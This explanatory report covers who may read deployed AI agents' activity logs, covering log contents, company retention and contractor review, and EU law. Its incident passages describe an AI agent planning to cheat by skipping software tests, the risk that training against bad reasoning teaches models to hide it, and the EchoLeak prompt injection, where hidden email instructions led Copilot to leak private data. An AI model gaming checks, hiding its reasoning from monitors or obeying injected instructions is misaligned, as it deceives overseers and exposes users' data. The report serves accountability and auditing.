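# Who may read the logs of deployed AI agents: access rules for auditors and developers

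## What do the logs of an AI agent contain, and who holds them?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. It may search a mailbox, fill in a web form, edit files or pay a bill. The user states a goal and the agent works out the steps, usually without asking for approval at each one. While the agent works, the surrounding system records what went into the model, what the model wrote, which outside programs it used and what they sent back. This record, with its times and identifiers, is the agent's activity log. A transcript is the readable text of one conversation or agent run, taken from the log.

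Activity logs matter because nobody is watching the agent most of the time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a "reduced-supervision paradox" in which an agent becomes more useful as its user stops checking each step, but holding anyone to account for its actions then depends more heavily on records and controls. The same records are full of private letters, medical details and trade secrets, often from people who never used the agent. Any rule on who may open them has to address both accountability and confidentiality.

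### One run, record by record

In an invented example, a travel agency offers its customers an assistant that can read their mail and change their bookings. The agency rents the model from a model developer, the company that trains the model and runs it on its own servers. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product. Ruth, one of the agency's customers, has a flight to Copenhagen on Thursday.

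The earliest text in the run is the agency's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything from the user. It tells the model to offer partner airlines first and never to accept a change fee above €150 without asking. The prompt contains no personal data, but a competitor would find it useful. Then, at 09:14 on Tuesday, Ruth reveals something about her health by typing that her hospital appointment has moved to Thursday. She asks the assistant to find her flight in her mail and move it to Friday morning.

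The log next records the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Here the model reasons in a few lines that the booking code is probably in an airline email, so it should search for one. It then issues a tool call, a structured request to an outside program. In this case it calls mail search with two parameters, the word "Copenhagen" and the last sixty days. The tool result, which is the text the program returns, consists of three emails: the airline's confirmation, a letter from the hospital with a nurse's name and direct telephone number, and a message from Ruth's brother Daniel, who writes at length about his divorce and mentions that he looks forward to the flight. Neither the nurse nor Daniel has agreed to anything, and they may not know that the assistant exists.

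The model generates more reasoning: there are seats on Friday at 07:40, and the €90 fee is under the limit. It calls the airline's booking tool with the code and the new flight. The tool result confirms the change for two passengers. The final answer to Ruth is: "Done. You fly on Friday at 07:40. The fee was €90."

Daniel was on the same booking code, so he now has a seat on Friday instead of Thursday, and he has received no message about the change. Shi and DiFranzo use a similar case, a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel, to show that the person who delegates a task is not always the person it affects. They also warn that a short summary can hide the decisive step, and here anyone who read only Ruth's final answer would count the run as a success.

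Along with the text, the logs contain a user number, a session number, the model version, a timestamp for each step and perhaps a location. They also contain records from the scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles prompts, passes tool calls along and applies filters. One such filter compared the fee with the €150 limit and allowed the call.

The identifiers in a log may not show everyone behind an action. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a paper from a software vendor, points out that agents often pass work down a chain: a person instructs a planning agent, which instructs an executing agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation systems typically record only the most recent caller. If the agency's assistant worked this way, the airline's records could show a change by the agency's booking software and nothing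 about Ruth. Tallam also observes that the risk often lies in a sequence of actions, each of which the rules permit. In this example, the rules allowed both reading the mail and changing the booking. No single line of the log shows the mistake, so a reader has to compare the tool result, which lists two passengers, with the final answer, which mentions one.

The chain of thought could help explain why it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts agent errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. The agent may have overlooked the second name, or it may have noticed the name and assumed that brother and sister wanted to stay together, which would need a different fix. The paper cites an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the software tests. But it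 also notes that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and that training a model against bad reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour. A chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of why an agent acted than a tool call is of what it did.

### Who has which copy

The records of Ruth's run are in more than one place. The table reflects how the components connect in this case, and other products divide the records differently.

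| Record | Model developer | Deployer (the agency) | Tool providers | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Receives it | Wrote it | No | Usually no |
| Ruth's message | Receives it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The three emails | Receives the text the agent read | Yes, if it stores tool results | The mail host has the originals | Has the originals |
| Chain of thought | Yes | All of it, a summary or nothing | No | Whatever the app displays |
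| Call to the booking tool | As the model wrote it | As the agency's software sent it | The airline has it as it arrived | Usually no |
| Booking before and after the change | Only what the tool result mentions | Only what the tool result mentions | The airline has both | A confirmation email, perhaps |
| Account settings and permissions | No | Some | Some | Yes |

Some model developers offer zero data retention, a contract term under which they do not store the customer's inputs and outputs after serving them. The agency may then have the only copy of the transcript. If the raw chain of thought never left the model developer's servers, no copy of it survives.

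Some facts never enter the agent's log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The user may be the only one who knows which accounts she gave the agent access to and how she configured her browser, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such details, as ordinary software does after a crash.

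EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported in 2025, shows what information outsiders lack. Copilot is an assistant that reads a company's mail and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose private information without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to stop the malicious input and the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as hostile and complied anyway. To settle that, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, they would want the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text, along with documents on Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

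### What to record, and for how long

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* has the most detailed list of what to keep. It defines an activity log broadly, as all inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and any second model that checks the work of the first. For the model, these are the system prompt, the user's prompts, outside material such as web pages or emails, the reasoning text, and the responses and actions. Each entry should include a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component.

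The paper asks for more about tools than most logs would hold by default:

- the calls the agent made or attempted, and what came back, including errors
- the instructions the agent had for using the tool
- how the agent got access, for instance through the user's password, the developer's credentials or an account it created itself
- what personal information the tool had available for tailoring its responses
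- the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart

The last item would have settled Daniel's case quickly, because the airline's record of the booking before the change lists two passengers on Thursday.

Investigators may also need to run the episode again, which requires more than a complete log. They need the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and in serious cases the scaffolding code or deeper access to the model.

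AI companies give some of the same advice. Google asks agent developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning, and to secure the logs separately because they are worth stealing. OpenAI has proposed a ledger of actions that would let users check an agent's work without approving every step. Such a ledger would have shown Ruth the words "two passengers".

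Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store complete logs for a default period, whose length they don't specify, and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer from the start where harm is more likely or more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions, have access to accounts that can make purchases, or view weapon-related material. As an example of existing practice, they cite Anthropic, which in May 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies, apart from any retention the law required. Thirty days is enough for Daniel, who finds out at the airport on Thursday, but the logs would already be deleted for a nurse who learns in the autumn that her phone number passed through three companies' systems in the spring.

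Longer retention gives investigators more evidence, but it also keeps more private correspondence in storage. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff but do not say how to balance it. They concede that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, and suggest that strict eligibility rules for such contracts could at least lower the rate of misuse among the customers who get them. They base their advice on an analogy with aviation and other fields that routinely investigate accidents, and on the EchoLeak example. They did not test whether investigators who have all these records find causes more often than those who have only some.

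### Who might want to read them

Engineers at the model developer and the agency want to see the run so they can repair the fault. Safety staff look for misuse and for model behaviour that recurs across many customers, so they care about Ruth's run mainly if there are others like it. Either company may hire outside contractors to review or label text. A customer's administrators manage accounts at an organisation that buys an AI service, as the agency does from the model developer. If the customer is an employer, its administrators may be reading their colleagues' messages.

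Auditors check other people's conduct against a standard. An internal auditor works for the company but outside the team being audited, and an external auditor comes from another organisation. Regulators want to know whether the company broke a rule. A court wants evidence for one dispute, such as Daniel's claim for a missed day of work. Affected persons may have no account with anyone in the chain.

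According to Shi and DiFranzo, developers need the detailed sequence of steps, the exceptions and the state of the environment, while operators need current warnings. Auditors need to know where a record came from, which version of the policy applied, which permissions were in force and what the company decided. Users need a clear account of the consequential actions and of what they can still change. Daniel may need only the action that concerned him, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to have it corrected. One trace rarely serves all of them, because the full version exposes too much and a summary may leave out what is in dispute. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend a separate view for each role, all tied to the same action identifier and source record.

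Public documents on AI agents describe how activity is recorded far more often than how people can use those records to object. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents, 46 of them research papers. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, but a way for people to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. They chose documents rich in technical detail and counted only public information, so they may have missed companies' complaint procedures. Public databases of AI incidents do not fill the gap, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions and lack activity logs, as Ezell and colleagues note.

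### From counts to raw transcripts

Access comes in degrees. Each step down this table gives the reader more of the evidence and more of other people's lives.

| Level | What a reader learns of Ruth's run | Would Daniel's problem show? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and metadata | One of 1,300 rebookings on Tuesday; two tool calls; no errors | Only if someone thought to record the number of passengers |
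| Aggregated summaries | Many customers move flights for medical reasons | Only if many runs share the fault |
| De-identified text | The conversation, with names, numbers and the booking code removed | Yes, if the removal leaves "two passengers" in place |
| Raw transcripts | Everything in the text, including the divorce | Yes |

This order is approximate. De-identification, the removal of names and other details that point to a person, lowers the risk of recognition but doesn't eliminate it. A colleague who knows that Ruth had a hospital appointment and a trip to Copenhagen that week would still recognise her. Metadata can also be revealing if it includes locations and times. "Raw" here means unsummarised, and a raw transcript can still lack the scaffolding records and the airline's record of what happened.

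An access level determines how much of a record someone sees, but not which records they see. Under need-to-know access, a reader may open only the records that a stated task requires. For example, a support engineer handling Daniel's complaint may open Ruth's run but no other customer's.

A random sample is a set of records drawn by chance from a complete list, where each record has a known probability of being selected. If an auditor randomly draws 400 of the agency's 40,000 monthly runs, Ruth's run has a 1 in 100 chance of being selected, whether or not Daniel complains.

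## Who reads the logs now, and for what reasons?

Whether a model developer's staff may read a transcript depends mainly on the type of account it came from. OpenAI's staff and contractors may read conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve the model, unless the user has changed a setting. By default, they may not read business customers' conversations for this purpose, and some business contracts require the developer to store nothing. Developers can therefore read a great deal of what people type into a chatbot at home, but much less of what agents do inside hospitals, banks or Ruth's travel agency.

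### Personal accounts

As of December 2026, OpenAI gives four reasons for a person to open the content of a consumer account:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to answer a support request or troubleshoot a fault in the product
- to handle legal matters
- to improve the model, unless the user has opted out

The readers may be employees or outside service providers with confidentiality obligations. OpenAI describes their access as need-to-know, trains its authorised personnel in security and privacy beforehand, and logs all access to user content. Its help page describes no way for users to see that log.

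When people read logs for the first three reasons, an event such as a complaint or a court order has usually pointed them to particular conversations. If Ruth had used ChatGPT and written to support, an engineer would need to read only her conversation. But almost any conversation could help improve a model, so for that purpose the need-to-know rule limits who may read conversations far more than which ones they may read.

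Legal access can also be very broad. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI publicly objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations.

Users can refuse only the fourth purpose. The setting for this, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Switching it off applies to new conversations. Even after an opt-out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives an answer in it a thumbs up or down. Whatever the setting, OpenAI may also use content from sessions under Daybreak Blue, a programme for more sensitive work. Its reason is that this content helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, but it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

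Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for the additional context it takes from the user's working environment, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it. An agent's environment can contain much more than its user typed. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed, but that advice is harder to follow with an agent that can open a mailbox and retrieve an account of someone's divorce than with a chatbot.

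Daniel has no setting to change, either. All these choices belong to the account holder.

When a user clears a chat, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days unless it has to keep the chat for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified it and detached it from the account. Conversations prepared for human review could well fall into the last group, and OpenAI gives no end date for keeping de-identified copies. A user who clears a chat may therefore be too late to withdraw it.

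Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, also has people review consumer chats. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company detaches chats from the user's ID before any review and limits access to a small number of staff involved in model training. It also uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive details.

It is less clear what happens to the conversations of Claude users who never change the privacy setting. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes human review at Anthropic as limited to users who switch the setting on. But Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, permits training on conversations unless the user opts out. Under the policy, even after an opt-out, Anthropic will still use conversations flagged for safety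 review and anything the user reports to it, for instance through the feedback button.

Google is more direct about human review. In the privacy information for its Gemini assistant, it warns that "humans may review some saved chats", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

### Project Lily

The most detailed account of such reading is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which the news site 404 Media published on 14 September 2026 and which draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts. Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, which could include whole conversations, and rate ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI called the programme Project Lily internally. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users at the time, and a person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine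 a contractor analysing what they wrote.

International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that a reviewer reads the conversation, summarizes what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of ChatGPT's reply and scores them from one to seven. A firm called Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the reviewers, and Mercor, an AI-training company, handles their pay. One contractor said the work paid more than $50 an hour and was repetitive, with guidelines that changed often and sometimes contradicted each other.

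The reviewer also sees a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which is an overview of the user's earlier interactions with ChatGPT. It can include personal circumstances and, in some cases, where the user may live.

OpenAI removes usernames and runs the text through a model called Privacy Filter, which is meant to strip out names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI conceded to 404 Media that the filter can miss unusual identifying details and content that is personal only in context, particularly in short conversations. The memories summary probably makes this worse, because it gives the reader context that the conversation lacks.

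In a number of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential.

Project Lily's contractors work mainly on ChatGPT's style. They try to make it less sycophantic and less inclined to talk as if it were a person, with fewer emojis and less "AI-speak". Cox links the concern about sycophancy to GPT-4o, an earlier model whose flattery, according to several lawsuits, contributed to users' suicides. Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts. Tom's Hardware notes that the project is separate from OpenAI's manual checks for people at risk of harm.

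Hundreds of people reading real transcripts may therefore do little to uncover harmful actions by agents. A Lily reviewer would probably give the final answer Ruth received a good score, since it is short, polite and has no emojis. She would mark it down for Daniel's wrong flight only if she had the tool results and had been told to check them.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer directly, but after the story ran, it pointed to a help page that lists improving model performance as one reason people may access chats. Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old.

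OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but where few users were likely to see it. *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the page a user would consult about the setting, describes it in terms of training and still did not mention human readers in November 2026, two months after the story. The August version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* does not mention them either. A user could read both pages closely, leave the setting on, and reasonably suppose that only software would process her chats. This does not settle whether a notice on a help page satisfies European law on informing users.

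Two ChatGPT users took the matter to court within days, filing a proposed class action on 16 September that accuses OpenAI of misleading them about privacy. They allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The figure of millions is the plaintiffs' claim. Cox wrote of a "massive stream" of prompts and hundreds of readers, which doesn't establish a total number of conversations reviewed.

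Using outside firms also gives OpenAI more organisations to supervise. Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach involving the company. International Business Times reports no connection between the breach and Project Lily.

### Business accounts and the employer's copy

None of this applies by default to organisations that buy OpenAI's business products. OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces unless the organisation chooses to share it. The same default covers the API, the interface through which a company such as the travel agency would build a model into its own product. An organisation can opt in for a single project or for all of them. If the agency rented its model from OpenAI and had not opted in, OpenAI would not use Ruth's run to improve its models.

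Employers are another likely reader of logs from business accounts. Organisations can set their own rules for retention, compliance and access in a managed workspace. Someone with a free personal account can download her own data and delete her account, while an employee generally has to ask the workspace owner to do either. Some university workspaces allow exports if an administrator enables them.

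The employer can also use a compliance interface, which lets its own software export staff conversations for archiving or investigation. An internal auditor can then examine what happened without asking OpenAI's staff for access. But if an employee uses ChatGPT at work to draft a complaint about her manager, her employer may be able to read it.

OpenAI's compliance log goes back only 30 days, which is awkward for audits because they tend to happen after the fact. An auditor who arrives on 1 April to examine the first quarter would find records only from about 2 March onward. Evidence from January and February would be available only if the customer had exported the records in time or kept the conversations elsewhere.

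Even an archive that looks complete needs checking, because the organisation being audited assembled it. If one week's export failed, it might be an accident, but the missing logs could be the ones the auditor needs. The auditor would want to compare the archive with independent figures, such as usage totals on invoices, before treating it as complete. A customer that expects audits should export logs well before the 30-day window closes and store the copies where the people being audited cannot edit them.

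When a deployer has built its own agent, the deployer's own storage matters more. The travel agency's auditor would start with what the agency's software recorded about Ruth's run. If the agency discarded the three emails after the model read them, the auditor could not recover them from a compliance log for staff conversations.

### Anthropic's attempt to require retention

Customers with confidential material have reason to want zero data retention, because a developer's employees cannot later read text that the developer never stored.

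In June 2026 Anthropic tried to limit zero data retention by requiring at least 30 days' retention for a group of its most capable models. The company said it would delete prompts and answers automatically after that period unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required it to keep them. Customers eligible for zero data retention could still use older Claude models on their existing terms.

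The rule applied wherever a customer rented the model, even through an intermediary such as Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amazon's cloud, AWS, offered the affected models only to customers who selected a setting that let AWS retain data and share it with the model's developer.

The requirement came with controls on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic recorded each access in a log that reviewers could not suppress or alter. Eligible organisations could manage their own encryption keys and receive logs intended to show them any access to their data. OpenAI's consumer help page also describes access logging, but only as an internal practice.

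These assurances did not satisfy enough customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement. Enterprises had complained that it made the company's best models difficult to use with sensitive information. By then, OpenAI was offering approved business customers zero data retention with its most capable models, which gave dissatisfied customers an alternative.

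Anthropic's replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under the plan announced in September, customers with zero data retention would keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. The company's later terms, which also name Fable 5.2, cover zero data retention and the new safeguards together.

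The table sets out the main arrangements. Policies in this area changed several times during 2026, so the dates matter.

| Account and date | Human access or reuse | What the user or customer can refuse | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, November–December 2026 | Employees and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and model improvement | Model improvement, with exceptions for feedback and Daybreak sessions | OpenAI deletes cleared chats within 30 days, except de-identified copies and those it needs for security or legal reasons |
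| Claude personal accounts, 2026 | A small number of training staff, for model improvement | Model improvement, except for flagged or reported chats | Anthropic detaches the user ID before review |
| OpenAI business workspaces and API, November–December 2026 | No model improvement by default; employers can export workspace conversations | The organisation decides whether to opt in | Workspace settings or the contract determine retention; the compliance log covers 30 days |
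| Anthropic's most capable models for businesses, June 2026 | Reviewers, with a tamper-proof access log | Customers could not refuse retention and still use these models | Anthropic kept it for at least 30 days, and longer for safety investigations or legal duties |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 for eligible businesses, September 2026 | No stored copy for Anthropic's staff to read | Retention by Anthropic | No copy at Anthropic; under the planned system, the customer keeps the records |

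### The deployments a developer cannot audit

Both sides of the dispute over retention had a reasonable case. A safety team may need to compare sessions from several days to recognise misuse, because someone can divide a harmful project into requests that look harmless individually. That comparison becomes much harder if the developer discards each session as soon as it ends. An automated filter can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but if the filter misses one, the developer has no transcript to review.

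A hospital's position is different because its records concern patients who never chose Anthropic or OpenAI. Keeping a copy on another company's servers for 30 days gives thieves, courts and curious employees another possible way to get them. A promise to log access helps the hospital find out who looked at the records, but it doesn't undo the disclosure.

OpenAI handles these risks differently across products. It reserves the right to use content from Daybreak sessions on personal accounts, even if the user has opted out, to improve its safeguards against cyber misuse. But it offers approved business customers its most capable models without storing their text. The difference may be justified, since a vetted company has a contract to lose. Still, a contract gives OpenAI a remedy only after it learns of misconduct, and zero data retention makes misconduct harder to discover.

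Zero data retention is unlikely to remove transcripts at random. Organisations with medical files, legal correspondence or trade secrets have the strongest reasons to demand it, and their agents may have access to systems where mistakes can do serious harm. A random sample of the transcripts a developer holds leaves these customers out, however large the sample is. A low rate of serious errors in personal chats would be weak evidence about the error rate of an agent that changes prescriptions or moves money.

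Under Anthropic's planned system, these customers would have to keep the records, which could make incidents there easier to investigate. An investigator's access would depend on what the customer had agreed to and how well it had kept the records. A customer whose own agent caused the harm might also have reasons to delay.

Some faults are also hard for any single customer to recognise. Suppose a scheduling agent used by fifty hospitals occasionally moves the wrong patient's appointment when two people share a booking. Each hospital might find one strange case a month and blame a clerk. The model developer is in the best position to notice that all fifty have the same problem, but under zero data retention it has none of the transcripts.

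## What does the law require to be kept, protected and disclosed?

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of some AI systems for at least six months. Those logs usually contain personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, limits who may read them, for what purpose, and how long companies may store them. Public authorities in the EU can demand logs from companies, but outside auditors have weaker rights. Illinois law will entitle auditors to the materials they reasonably need, but it doesn't mention logs. Neither California nor New York requires AI companies to be audited.

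### Which logs companies must keep

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk AI systems. Most of these operate in fields listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Others are safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as toys and lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but Ruth's travel assistant probably isn't, since it only changes bookings.

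Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their life, allowing people to recognise risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and supervise its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Because it has no such list for agents, a company could argue that a line reading "mail search, 3 results, 09:15" records the event, and discard the three emails.

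Articles 19 and 26 set how long logs must be kept. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Providers must keep the system's logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a May 2026 online copy of that provision, sets the same minimum for deployers and also covers only the logs they control. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documents that financial services law already requires.

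Six months is the minimum time for keeping logs. If a university's agent screens applicants in January and the rejected ones don't discuss their rejections with each other until the autumn, the university would have trouble arguing that keeping the logs for six months was long enough for a system with that purpose.

Under the Act, a recruitment firm that builds a screening agent on a rented model is the provider of the high-risk system. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, for which the Act has separate rules. If the firm also uses the agent itself, it is the deployer too, and both six-month duties fall on it. The firm can meet them even if the model developer retains no data, as long as the firm stores its own logs. But if the raw chain of thought never leaves the developer's servers, the firm has no control over it, and neither article appears to oblige anyone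 to preserve it.

A company can also become a provider without building anything. If a hospital starts using a general chatbot to rank emergency patients, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk system and gives it a provider's duties.

The Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. So no authority can have enforced the six-month minimum yet, and a company that deletes 30-day-old logs in December 2026 does not breach it.

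Even a company that keeps everything these articles require may be unable to prove what its agent did. Zhao constructs an example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends anything, and a separate server stores these permissions. The agent emails an attachment to a press address after its chat window logs a confirmation under a user's name. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. A storage migration destroyed the server's log for the hour when another email was sent, so nobody can establish whether anyone approved that email.

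An auditor who had only the agent's log would have found the confirmation and might have accepted it. Zhao therefore argues that a company should set the policy, the period, the records and the test before anyone judges a claim, and should identify who writes each record. An auditor checking a claim that an agent logs every external action also needs a record that the agent does not write. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle such a claim. In Ruth's case the airline holds the independent record, and the AI Act's logging articles do not give the agency's auditor access to it.

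### How the GDPR limits reading

The GDPR already applies to logs that contain personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The travel agency is the controller for Ruth's booking, and the model developer normally acts on the agency's instructions. OpenAI is the controller for a personal ChatGPT account.

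Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. The agency collected Ruth's messages to change her booking. An engineer who reads them to find out why Daniel lost his seat stays close to that purpose, while a marketing team looking for customers with hospital appointments does not. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the controller must consider how it relates to the old one, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and safeguards such as encryption. A company that expects an audit of its logs would do well to tell people so when it collects their data.

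Data minimisation limits the controller to data necessary for the purpose, and American health-privacy law has a similar rule of minimum necessary access. How much an auditor may read therefore depends on how the company defines the purpose. To investigate Daniel's complaint, a reader needs one transcript. To estimate how often the assistant moves the wrong passenger, she also needs transcripts from runs that nobody complained about, because some passengers will not have noticed or will have blamed the airline. Neither task requires anyone to read about the divorce. The principle does not rule out random samples, but it requires the company to show that fewer or less revealing records would not have been enough.

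Ruth's hospital appointment is health data, which the GDPR also prohibits using unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent or the need to pursue or defend a legal claim. A company's ordinary business interest in checking its product is not one of the exceptions. Auditors who open raw transcripts will eventually come across such data, and Ruth cannot consent for other people whose details appear in her mail.

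Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so for an assistant outside the high-risk list, the company has to justify its own period. A court can extend that period, as an American court did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs.

### Who has to tell users about the readers

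Controllers must tell people which recipients, or at least which kinds of recipient, will get their data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered whether this duty still applies when the recipient cannot tell whose data it has. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the agency had not told them about Deloitte.

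The Court held that the duty to inform applies when the controller collects the data, before any transfer, and must be assessed from the controller's viewpoint. Constantin applies this to the contractors of Project Lily. OpenAI knew whose conversation it was when it collected the text, so its duty does not depend on whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt.

Under the same ruling, coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. If de-identification works well enough, it may therefore reduce the contractors' own obligations, but OpenAI must still tell users about the contractors. The case concerned an EU agency, which falls under a parallel regulation, but the relevant rules closely match the GDPR's.

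The GDPR also requires the information to be easily accessible. The judgment does not settle whether a line on a help page is enough, so a regulator or court would have to decide.

A user may also have a right to learn afterwards that someone opened her records. In a 2023 case about Pankki S, a Finnish bank, a man who was both a customer and a former employee wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his account. The Court of Justice held that he could find out when and why they had looked, but could obtain their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the employees' own rights were taken into account. A European ChatGPT user could use the same argument to request entries from OpenAI's access log. De-identification makes such a request harder to answer, because a company that has detached a conversation from the user's account may no longer be able to tell her that a contractor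 read it.

Daniel and the nurse never dealt with the agency. The GDPR generally requires a controller that obtains someone's data from another source to inform that person within a month. An exception applies where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An agency whose assistant opens thousands of emails a day would probably rely on that exception and publish a general notice, which Daniel would have no particular reason to look for.

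### A request for erasure in the second month

Suppose that in March 2028 a recruitment firm in Belgium uses an agent to rank applicants and keeps the logs for six months. Lena applies on 1 March and does not get the job. In late April she asks the firm to erase everything it holds about her.

Lena's right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the GDPR. It applies on certain grounds, such as when the firm no longer needs the data or when Lena has withdrawn consent the firm relied on. The firm normally has a month to respond. It may refuse to the extent that EU law requires it to keep the data, as Article 26(6) of the AI Act does for the logs of high-risk systems. The firm can therefore keep the required logs until 1 September.

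The six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise in applicable Union or national law", and Article 26 mentions data protection law in particular. But the GDPR makes an exception for legal duties to keep data, while the AI Act makes its duty subject to the GDPR. The rules are therefore circular, and lawyers can resolve this in two ways.

One argument is that the firm must keep the log. The GDPR does not "provide otherwise", because its right to erasure excludes data that the law requires a company to store. If requests like Lena's ended the duty to keep the log, rejected applicants could unknowingly remove the evidence an authority would need to detect discrimination, and a firm that had discriminated might welcome their requests.

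The opposing argument is that lawmakers deliberately gave data protection priority, since Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. On this view, if the GDPR's principles call for deletion, the AI Act's duty to store the data no longer applies, and the firm cannot cite a legal obligation against Lena.

The argument for keeping the core of the log is stronger, because a minimum retention period would hardly be a minimum if any objection could end it. The argument for deletion has more force for text that Article 12 may not require. The article covers events, but an agent's transcript also contains entire letters. The firm should keep the record that the agent opened Lena's application at 10:12, applied a certain rule and ranked her thirty-eighth. It is less clear whether the firm may keep the paragraph of her cover letter about her mother's illness. Deleting that paragraph protects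 both women, but it could also destroy the only evidence that the agent marked Lena down because of it.

A cautious firm would replace Lena's name with a code and restrict the disputed text to people handling a complaint or an official inspection. It would delete the log on 1 September unless she had brought a claim. No court has applied Article 26(6), because it does not take effect until December 2027.

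For systems outside the high-risk list, the AI Act gives a company no reason to refuse an erasure request. If Ruth asked the travel agency to erase the log of her run, the agency would need a ground in the GDPR itself. Daniel's claim for a lost day's pay might provide one, because a company may keep data it needs to defend a legal claim. Wanting to keep logs in case an auditor comes is a much weaker ground.

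### Who can demand to see the records in Europe

The AI Act gives inspection powers mainly to public authorities. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise most high-risk systems. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models.

| Who asks | What they can obtain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Logs of high-risk systems (Article 21); documentation and the training, validation and testing data (Article 74) | It must give reasons for requesting logs, and the provider hands over only logs it controls |
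| European Commission | Documentation and other information from model developers (Article 91); access to the model itself (Article 92) | The request must serve to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks |
| A person whose data are in a log | A copy of her own personal data (GDPR Article 15) | The copy must not harm the rights of others |
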